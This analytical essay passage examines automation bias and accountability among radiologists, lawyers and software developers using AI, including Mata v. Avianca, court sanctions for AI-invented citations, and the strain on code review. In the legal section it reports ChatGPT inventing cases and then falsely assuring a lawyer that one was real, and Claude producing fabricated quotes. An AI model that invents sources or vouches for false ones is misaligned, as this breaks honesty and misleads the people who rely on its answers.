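Anyone who follows an AI because doing so is easier to defend will also follow its mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how often radiologists follow such mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with a supposed AI system suggesting a rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

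| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

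Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test radiologists without AI, so no one knows how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. Right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, and wrong ones probably lowered those in the second, so the difference between the columns does not measure only the harm done by wrong suggestions.

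Wrong reassurance can be as harmful as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which the typical radiologist's detection of cancers fell from 71 percent to 39 percent when the AI failed to flag them. Eye-tracking showed that radiologists also spent less time looking at those cancers. Missing a cancer because the AI did not flag it is an omission error, like the ones in the flight simulator. Fear of lawsuits may do little to prevent such errors, because Bernstein's mock jurors were more lenient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

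Radiologists describe themselves very differently. In the survey about brain bleeds, only 2 of the 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. They may have been describing a tool with many false alarms, and someone who doesn't trust a flag can still act on it to be safe. Participants in Dratsch's study also saw the AI's suggestion with the image, so many of them may never have formed a separate first impression to defend.

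Radiologists may still do better overall with AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard reading, and the reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI. An interim analysis found a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent in both groups, though the rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had felt obliged to follow every flag. However, the trial did not vary legal risk, and Swedish radiologists may worry less about lawsuits than American ones.

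### Other people's judgments and professionals' own behavior

The evidence on liability comes mostly from people judging an imaginary professional. Even the German physicians rated what another doctor had done. Studies that observed professionals making their own decisions did not test whether expecting a review changed those decisions.

| Study | Who took part | What the researchers measured | Did they vary expected review? |
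|---|---|---|---|
| Commerford and colleagues | Auditors | Their own proposed adjustments | No |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | Online workers | Their own reliance on advice | Indirectly, through the loan application |
| Bernstein's two experiments | Mock jurors | Blame for a radiologist | No |
| Tobia and colleagues | US adults | Ratings of a doctor's decision | No |
| Tacconelli and colleagues | US and German adults, German physicians | Ratings of a doctor's decision | No |
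| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Their own mammogram ratings | No |

The jury experiments give radiologists who know about them a reason to worry more about disagreeing with an AI than about agreeing with it, but many may never have heard of them. The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions even though no patient could sue them over the ratings, so people can defer to AI without fearing a lawsuit. Similarly, the auditors' reluctance to use AI evidence doesn't show that they were thinking about inspectors.

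Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making sure users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. His experiment didn't test this, and the jury research gives a reason for doubt. A radiologist who feels accountable for finding every cancer may examine a flagged mammogram more closely, but one who mainly fears having to explain an ignored flag can protect herself by reporting the flagged finding without looking more closely. A study could distinguish these two responses by telling half of its radiologists that the AI's marks would stay on the images permanently. Closer examination should help radiologists reject false flags while still accepting true ones, whereas self-protection should make them accept more true and false flags alike.

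## Lawyers who file AI-invented citations

Unlike a radiologist, who may never have to defend a reading in court, a lawyer knows before she starts writing a brief that an opponent will read it within weeks, looking for mistakes, and that the judge can fine her. Anyone can also look up whether a case she cites exists. Yet expecting a strict review does not always seem to be enough to make people check AI output. By late November 2026, a public database listed more than 2,300 court cases involving citations or other material that AI had made up.

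### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling in the case, describes what Schwartz did next.

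Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it produced a general argument that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases," and ChatGPT made them up. In the instructions that the judge quotes, Schwartz always asked for support for his side and never asked whether courts had rejected the argument.

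Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service, but when he looked up *Varghese*, supposedly an appeals court decision, he couldn't find it. The judge could not tell whether this was before Schwartz wrote the brief or before he sent the court a copy of the "decision" in April, but either way Schwartz didn't mention it. The search had correctly turned up nothing, but he testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up."

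Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had worked with him for more than 25 years. He read the brief for style and grammar but didn't read any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. In April, the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Although Schwartz realized that the court had looked for them and failed to find them, he gathered excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca submitted them with a sworn affidavit. Reading the opening passages of *Varghese* would have shown that it was fake, because it starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

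On May 4, the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz later said that he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real only after that order, and that ChatGPT said it was. His first affidavit had implied that he asked before submitting the cases, and the judge treated the change in his story as evidence of bad faith. The lawyers did not admit until May 25 that ChatGPT had produced the cases. In June, the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca or the court raised it.

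The lawyers responded like Tetlock's participants who had already recorded a position and then defended it. The lawyers also had more to lose by admitting a mistake.

### The duty to check

The judge could rely on an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under it, a lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. This duty applied to LoDuca even though he had written nothing, and he did not meet it by trusting an old colleague. The duty also continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning that it is fake breaks the rule again.

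The rule requires lawyers to check their citations, but it limits when judges can punish those who don't. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and after that the judge can punish an unreasonable mistake. A federal judge in New York who acts on his own initiative, as Castel did, must first find bad faith. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as bad faith, but sloppy research alone does not. A lawyer's punishment can therefore depend as much on how she responds when someone questions a citation as on whether she checked it.

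Later rulings have been more specific. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) cites a 2024 appeals court decision requiring lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, another appeals court warned in April 2026 that even AI tools from trusted legal publishers can still produce errors.

### Cases and sanctions by late 2026

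The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, belongs to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It can't include fake citations that nobody noticed. Vaquill counted the American entries on October 12, 2026.

| US cases in the database | Number |
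|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Involving people who represented themselves | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Involving lawyers, by year (2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 so far) | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Involving lawyers, with a fine or fee award | 158 (median $3,000) |
| Involving lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |

About 27 percent of the lawyers' cases have a recorded payment, about 20 percent have a recorded professional sanction, and some have both. The database's records of outcomes are incomplete, so the true shares may be higher.

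Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small firms often have fewer colleagues to check their work, and some, like Schwartz, have poorer access to legal databases. But these figures don't show that they are more careless, because small firms make up much of the profession and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files.

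The consequences vary widely. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a South Carolina lawyer who drafted a motion in a hurry over a weekend and admitted his mistake. He had to take a course but paid no fine. A lawyer from a very large firm filed more invented citations when she asked an Alabama court to reconsider its ruling. The court removed her from the case, and her firm paid more than $55,000 of the other side's fees. A federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience resigned. The largest payment in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, in an Oregon case where the court found that deleting the fake cases but keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up.

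Candor explains some of the variation in penalties. Vaquill quotes two appeals courts that said in 2026 they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been more open about what happened. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly, but it may do less to make them check citations before filing, because a lawyer who plans to apologize if caught can expect a smaller penalty.

### Work that passed through several people

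*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a brief. He said a law clerk had found fabricated quotes in the first draft, so he asked Claude to correct them. He then filed the new version without reviewing it, believing it was accurate. The judge found seven quotes that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

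The clerk caught errors in an earlier draft but did not check the revised one. The clerk may have expected the lawyer to fix the errors properly, but the lawyer left that to Claude. The lawyer had just seen evidence that the chatbot invented quotes, and he could have asked the clerk to check again.

In an Arizona case from 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a hired writer drafted the brief, a staff attorney supervised her, and a third lawyer answered for it in court. The judge found that most of the authorities cited in the brief were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. The third lawyer explained that both attorneys had relied on the writer's professionalism and past work. LoDuca had trusted Schwartz for much the same reason. A good record with ordinary research doesn't show that someone knows how to check a chatbot's cases. As with the two-person crews in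 the flight simulator, adding people did not ensure another check.

The last person to receive a brief may have little time to read it. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault for AI-invented authorities but sanctioned only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him may have been fair, but it could give lawyers in his position less reason to insist on seeing a brief earlier.

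### The lawyers' own explanations

404 Media collected lawyers' explanations from court records in dozens of cases. The lawyers were usually writing to a judge who was deciding whether to punish them, so they had reason to choose the most forgivable account. One New York lawyer swore that she manually checked citations against legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that the court found this obviously false, because checking any of the fabricated citations would have immediately shown that it was fake. The court fined her $2,500.

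Many lawyers said they didn't know that chatbots invent cases. This is believable for Schwartz, who used ChatGPT a few months after its release. Someone who sees no chance of an error has no reason to check, however large the penalty. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity about Schwartz to "inoculate" other lawyers, which he now considers naive. A California lawyer fined $10,000 in 2025 still said he hadn't known. But ignorance can't explain why the Louisiana lawyer trusted Claude again after his clerk found fabricated quotes.

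Others blamed a lack of time. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file had a paralegal draft his brief and said he was too busy to review it carefully. Lawyers in Michigan blamed an internet failure shortly before a midnight deadline. A deadline can explain why lawyers didn't read dozens of long decisions, but it doesn't explain as well why they didn't check that the decisions existed. Schwartz had obtained an extra month to respond to Avianca.

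404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Dividing the work clearly contributed to the Arizona errors, but it can't explain every case, since half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices. Some of those lawyers may have hired help, though. A Florida lawyer handling an unpaid appeal hired a freelance paralegal to help with his brief and filed it without checking the authorities it cited.

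Few lawyers would tell a judge that they hadn't expected to get caught. A lawyer in Hawaii whom a court had fined $100 came close to admitting it in a call with 404 Media, saying that nearly every lawyer uses AI and that it's only a problem if they get caught. A lawyer can expect an opponent to read a brief critically and still think the opponent will probably miss an error, because even a hostile reader may not look up every citation.

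That explanation doesn't fit the lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case. In June 2025, he filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. The judge ordered him to explain himself, and his response contained another false citation. Before the hearing, when he knew the court was examining his citations, he submitted another brief with a nonexistent case. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* quotes the judge's finding that he "was not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions." In February 2026, the judge entered judgment against his client because of the lawyer's conduct. In October, the court awarded the other side $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review.

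### Asking an AI to check an AI

The *Flycatcher* lawyer said he had run his brief through three rounds of AI review, though he never checked the citations himself. He may have believed the AI review was enough, but the judge found that he knew, or avoided learning, that his method would probably produce faulty citations.

The review seems to have achieved little. If each round had caught half of the remaining fake cases, 14 would have survived only if the first draft had contained 112, nearly twice as many cases as the finished brief cited in total. So the rounds must have caught far fewer than half, missed the same fakes each time or added new ones.

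A chatbot that invented a case can also give a plausible assurance that the case is real. Unless the chatbot searches court records, that assurance adds almost no independent evidence. Asking the chatbot a follow-up question had the same weakness in Liu and colleagues' study of planted errors. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that legal citations are easy to fake because they follow a standard format, and that the only way to know whether one exists is to check it.

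Software can still help if it compares citations with an outside source. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that do this, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. But lawyers have to know what a tool searches. A Louisiana lawyer told a court that she had mistakenly verified her citations with an AI-assisted research product instead of the same publisher's ordinary database.

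Finding a case in a database also doesn't show that the brief describes it correctly. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors by LawDistrict, a legal services company. Fabricated citations made up 53 percent, misrepresentations of real cases 26 percent and false quotations 20 percent. Lawyers can catch the last two kinds only by opening the decision, which takes longer than checking that the case exists.

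### Why the count can't measure deterrence

Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating, because the database had 574 American cases from the first half of 2026 and 526 from all of 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that cases worldwide fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Both can be true, since cases could have fallen during 2026 and still been more frequent than in 2025.

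The latest figures will probably rise, because cases from earlier quarters are still being added. The database's total grew by 150 in about six weeks, from 2,184 on October 10 to the 2,334 that Robert gives. Robert counts 117 cases in the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the added cases must date from before October. The database also dates cases by the court's decision, which can come months after the filing, so a fall in the third quarter of 2026 may partly reflect how lawyers worked in the spring or earlier.

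A rise or fall in the number of database entries doesn't show whether sanctions work. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1 percent contain a fake case, and courts identify a fifth of those. The database gains 20 entries. Two years later, lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, 0.5 percent contain a fake case, and courts identify three fifths of those. The database gains 300 entries, 15 times as many, even though the share of briefs with a fake case has halved.

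These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but both AI use and the detection of fake citations have probably increased. In a survey Hicks cites, 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Judges and opponents now know to look for fake cases and have better tools for finding them. Lawyers who read about a sanction and start checking their citations, or stop using AI, never appear in the database.

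The decline in 2026 is equally weak evidence that sanctions work. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. Errors may also have become harder to notice. Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who have no license to lose, so the total could fall without any change in lawyers' behavior.

Measuring whether sanctions deter fake citations would require a random sample of all briefs, including those nobody challenged. Researchers could check every citation against court records and calculate the share of briefs that contain a fake, separately for lawyers and for people representing themselves. They could compare courts that had just imposed a well-publicized sanction with similar courts that had not, over the same months, so that improvements in AI would affect both groups. They would also need to ask lawyers whether they had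 heard about the sanction and how likely they thought a court was to catch a fake.

To find out whether lawyers were checking more or just using AI less, researchers would need records of their work. With lawyers' permission, researchers could use legal database logs to see whether they had opened the decisions they cited, and could survey them about whether they had used AI. A court could also run an experiment by telling a randomly chosen half of its lawyers in advance that software would check every citation in their next brief. Researchers would check both groups' briefs in the same way, so any difference in the number of fake citations would come from expecting the check and not from better detection.

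## Software developers and other knowledge workers whose colleagues check their work

Many software developers expect a colleague to look at nearly everything they write, whereas lawyers can file briefs for years before a judge questions one of their citations. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes modern code review as a process in which one or more developers inspect a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines she wants to add or remove. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve the request. Once they approve it, someone merges it into the shared code. If the change later causes trouble, a developer can revert (undo) it.

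Reviewers look for defects, but code review also spreads knowledge of the code, improves its design and helps new colleagues learn. Code review meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability: authors know about the review before they start, and reviewers usually understand the subject and have a legitimate reason to ask questions. Reviewers can run the code or read it line by line, whereas the analyst's manager sees only figures produced elsewhere. But reviewers can't see whether the author read the code before submitting it.

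### Why engineers feel accountable for their code

In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) studied what makes engineers feel accountable for the quality of their code. They analyzed interviews from October 2023 and January 2024 with 16 engineers, and identified four motives. The engineers had personal standards that were higher than their team's, wanted to do the right thing even if nobody enforced it, took pride in good code and cared about their reputation.

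Of the four motives, only reputation clearly depends on someone else seeing the work. The other three are closer to responsibility than to accountability as defined earlier. One engineer said nobody would ask her whether her code was clean, but she took care so that new developers could understand it. Another wanted his code to be good enough that he would keep his job if his company cut a fifth of its developers. Review probably matters more to the second engineer than to the first. The interviews can't show how common each attitude is, or how these motives compare with pay and promotion, because the researchers were looking for motives that come from within.

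In February 2024, the researchers ran four online focus groups with 23 developers hired through Upwork. For the first hour, participants acted out reviews of short programs the researchers had written. In one group, junior developers reviewed a senior colleague's code, and in another, the comments were public. The third group reviewed code shared between teams, and the fourth reviewed technically complex code.

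Participants said that a reviewer who approves a change becomes accountable for it along with the author. Alami and colleagues call this a shift from individual to collective accountability. They base this partly on participants saying "I" in the interviews and "we" in the focus groups. But the interviews and focus groups involved different people, and anyone discussing code in a group has a reason to say "we."

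Sharing accountability could make code better or worse. A reviewer who expects blame for a bug has a reason to read carefully, but an author who expects the reviewer to share the blame has less reason to check the code. In the flight simulator, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. The focus groups don't show whether the same happens in code review, because nobody measured how carefully authors checked their work.

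### When a language model is the reviewer

In the second hour, participants discussed reviews by ChatGPT. Eighteen of them had submitted Python code they had written, and the researchers had asked ChatGPT to review it as an expert. Several participants thought the feedback was good, and one said it raised security issues he might not have considered. But they didn't feel accountable to ChatGPT. One said he might not act on its suggestions unless they concerned a very big problem.

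Participants gave two reasons why a review by ChatGPT felt different. One developer said that she alone would be responsible for her code if a language model reviewed it, which could make her more careful. Another said there would be less accountability because there was "no reputation in the game," which could make him less careful. In *Engagement in Code Review*, a later paper, Alami et al. (2025) describe accountability between colleagues as a kind of social contract. They found that engineers answer to their own professional standards instead when a language model does the reviewing.

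The focus groups can't show which effect is stronger. Participants had finished their code long before ChatGPT reviewed it, so expecting its review could not have changed how they wrote it. They had also filled in a questionnaire about pride, integrity and reputation, and had just spent an hour talking with human reviewers when they discussed ChatGPT, which may have made these concerns seem more important. Some of their distrust was specific to the tool. One participant said ChatGPT couldn't see the rest of his code, so participants might have more respect for a reviewing tool that could.

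### Preparing AI-written code for a colleague

The focus groups were about AI as a reviewer, but developers now also use coding agents, AI programs that write and edit code from a short instruction. A developer who expects a colleague to review the code could make the reviewer's job easier by giving the agent a small task, asking it for tests and an explanation, and reading everything before submitting it. There is only limited evidence that expecting a review makes developers take these precautions, and much of it is self-reported.

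GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, interviewed developers about how they review code. Some asked Copilot to review their changes before opening a pull request. This often removed trivial problems, such as missing tests, and reduced the back-and-forth with reviewers by about a third. One participant in the Alami focus groups said he would use ChatGPT for a first review before his colleagues saw the code.

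Here developers ask the AI to find what a colleague would probably complain about. That saves the colleague time, but the author can do it without understanding the code. A reviewer who sees tidy code with a full set of tests may also overestimate how carefully the author checked it. GitHub has an interest in good results for Copilot, and the estimate of a third comes from interviews, not from a comparison of similar pull requests.

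Reviewers report that some authors do much less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzed 239 survey responses from people who review code. Of these reviewers, 77.8 percent had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. Most also said that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a source of pressure. A few commented on changes that arrived without context, that nobody seemed to take responsibility for, or that merely repeated a tool's output. These authors presumably knew that someone would look at their code. But reviewers can only guess whether an author read it, and they may remember the worst submissions best.

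Project records show behavior more directly, but not the reasons for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) in open-source projects, where outsiders can contribute. Most AI-assisted pull requests closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted requests from contributors who owned none of the existing code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while requests written without AI showed the opposite pattern. Outsiders may have used AI mainly for small, safe changes that needed little discussion. Still, a contributor who expected a thorough review would often have been wrong, and might expect less next time.

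*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. This suggests that developers were not giving AI smaller tasks to help their reviewers. After the company began pushing AI use in mid-2025, the median was 66 lines for pull requests the company labeled as AI-authored and 41 for the others.

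AI may use more lines for the same job, so larger pull requests don't prove that authors gave it larger tasks. The researchers had no record of the instructions given to the AI and couldn't see whether authors read the code. The time between saving a first version and sending the change to reviewers was about 3 percent shorter for AI-labeled changes than for other changes of similar size. This gives no sign that authors spent extra time reading the AI-labeled changes, but they could have read them before saving the first version.

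### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers by email to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure of success was merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
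| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The email itself seems to have changed little. Output rose when individual developers started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, after allowing for company-wide changes in each month. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

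The total number of pull requests grew faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment.

The percentages in the table understate the increase in code that received no human comment or review, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number without any human comment rose from about 61 to about 245, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

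In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 100 developers at five companies what they expected of code review over the next five years. Many expected it to remain essential and to take at least as much effort as it did then. Almost all expected language models to take part in it.

### What the stable revert rate shows

The company reverted a slightly smaller share of its changes despite the thinner review, and the share of pull requests that reviewers merged stayed fairly stable. One might conclude that the lost reviews had been catching few problems.

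The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because overloaded reviewers who approve everything would keep it high. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after a change has caused a problem, but they reveal only problems that someone notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. Developers usually correct small bugs directly instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes were for old mistakes or new ones. In the weeks after an AI-labeled change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same collection of code, but also more likely to open a new feature there. So these authors seem to have been busier in general, rather than spending more of their time on repairs.

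None of these measures covers code that works today but will be hard to change next year. They also don't show whether colleagues still learn from each other's code, which is one purpose of review.

Counting comments is an imperfect measure of how deeply people review. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. If an AI tool has already pointed out missing tests, a human reviewer has less to write, even if she reads just as closely. The drop from 39 to 21 percent may therefore exaggerate the loss of attention. But the number of approvals without comment per reviewer doubled, and it seems unlikely that reviewers had time to read all those changes as carefully as before.

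Reviewers don't seem to go easier on AI-written code than on other code. In GitHub's interviews, they said they examined it as closely as code from other developers. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested this with eye tracking. Participants reviewed four short Python files containing planted faults, with some of the code labeled as written by a fictional AI tool. They gave the labeled code about the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. In He and colleagues' data, AI-labeled changes received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They also took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. So human review seems to be declining because reviewers have too much to read, rather than because they trust AI.

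### If authors know that reviewers are overloaded

He et al. measured what reviewers did, not what developers expected them to do. But developers would almost certainly notice the change, since someone who used to get comments on two in five pull requests now gets them on one in five. Unlike the analyst whose manager secretly reads every line, these developers have good evidence of how closely people read their work.

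This lowers r, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, in the earlier condition for when checking is worthwhile (p × d × r × S > c). Suppose reviewers who comment on a change catch half of its errors and those who don't comment catch none. Then r falls from about 0.20 to about 0.11. With the analyst's other numbers (a 0.05 chance of an error, a 0.8 chance of finding it and a penalty equal to 600 minutes), the expected saving from a check falls from 4.7 minutes to 2.5, so a four-minute check is no longer worth the author's time.

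AI reviewers may compensate for some of the lost human review. They looked at most of the company's pull requests by the end, so the chance that something would catch an error may not have fallen at all. But if the Alami participants are typical, an author has less to lose when a machine corrects her than when a colleague does. In that case r stays high but S falls, so the author still has less reason to check. She may leave the checking to the AI reviewer, since fixing what it finds is easier than looking for mistakes herself.

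Some developers may check their work more when they know that nobody else will. The engineer who kept her code clean for future colleagues did so without needing a reviewer. Developers may also expect to be blamed if the software fails later, whoever approved it. Such people might take more care over a change that will be approved automatically than over one that a senior colleague will read.

The company had also made its engineers accountable for something other than quality, like the flight-simulator students whose accountability for speed or tracking didn't reduce their errors. Counting merged pull requests gives engineers a reason to submit the next one rather than reread the last. Engineers could also raise their count by splitting work into small pieces, but the pull requests grew larger, which suggests that splitting wasn't the main reason for the increase.

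The revert rate may have stayed stable because authors were as careful as ever, or because better AI models made fewer mistakes while authors became less careful. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests to AI review and automatic approval, which might help researchers tell these explanations apart. If authors could tell in advance which changes would skip human review, researchers could compare how much authors edited the AI's code and how many tests they ran in each case. The researchers would need to compare similar changes, since the company probably chose safer ones for automatic approval.

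### What makes other knowledge workers check

Most office work has no equivalent of the pull request. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in a wide range of occupations who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it and said whether they had thought critically during each one, and why or why not.

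Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or about 59 percent. Critical thinking here included directing the AI as well as checking its answers. The researchers sorted participants' descriptions of what they did into several types.

| What people described doing | Participants (out of 319) |
|---|---|
| Checking output against clear requirements, such as whether code ran | 125 |
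| Comparing information with outside sources | 114 |
| Judging output by looser standards, such as relevance or practicality | 77 |
| Writing or revising instructions carefully | 30 |
| Checking the sources that the AI cited | 23 |
| Deciding on a goal before using the AI | 6 |

Some of these people clearly had a reader in mind. One used ChatGPT to prepare a specification for a client and checked that each piece of text met the client's requirements. Another considered whether the output would attract a recruiter's attention, which is sensible for a job application but doesn't test whether the text is accurate. A teacher noticed that a draft image for a lesson on washing hands had no soap dispensers, so she changed her instructions to include them.

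Lee and colleagues found that people thought critically mainly to improve their work, avoid bad outcomes or develop their skills. A bad outcome could be a manager's criticism, but it could also be giving someone poor medical advice that no one ever traces back to the writer. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of this critical thinking came from expecting a review.

Three kinds of obstacle kept people from checking the AI's work. Some saw no need to check, particularly in routine or low-stakes tasks. Others lacked motivation because they were short of time or didn't see checking as part of their job. Wiles suspected that some managers of "AI employees" didn't see it as part of theirs either. Still others lacked the ability, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough to improve the AI's answer.

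People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, were more likely to report it. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) points out that in the survey, confidence about the particular task mattered, while general trust in generative AI did not significantly predict critical thinking.

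These results fit the condition for worthwhile checking. People who are confident in the AI think p, the chance of an error, is low. People who are confident in their ability to evaluate its output think d, the chance of finding an error, is high, and they may also need less time to check. Lee and colleagues did not measure r and S, the parts of the condition that depend on a reviewer. A follow-up survey could ask who would read the work, how closely, and what would happen if they found a mistake.

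By Fok and Weld's standard, a person who knows that a tool is reliable at a task is right to check it less, so confidence in the AI isn't necessarily a failing. The causation may also run the other way, since people who check often will find more mistakes and may lose confidence in the AI.

All of these findings are self-reported. To make sure participants understood the term "critical thinking," the researchers first showed them examples of it, such as checking code for accuracy. This may have prompted participants to remember doing it, so 59 percent could be too high. People also can't report errors they never noticed, and like the pilots in Mosier's experiment, they may remember checks they never made.

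Expecting a review would probably help most with the second obstacle, motivation. A worker who knows that her manager will ask where a figure came from can no longer treat checking as someone else's job, and the manager can allow time for it. The question might also make her aware of a risk she hadn't considered. But expecting a review would do little for a worker who doesn't know the subject.
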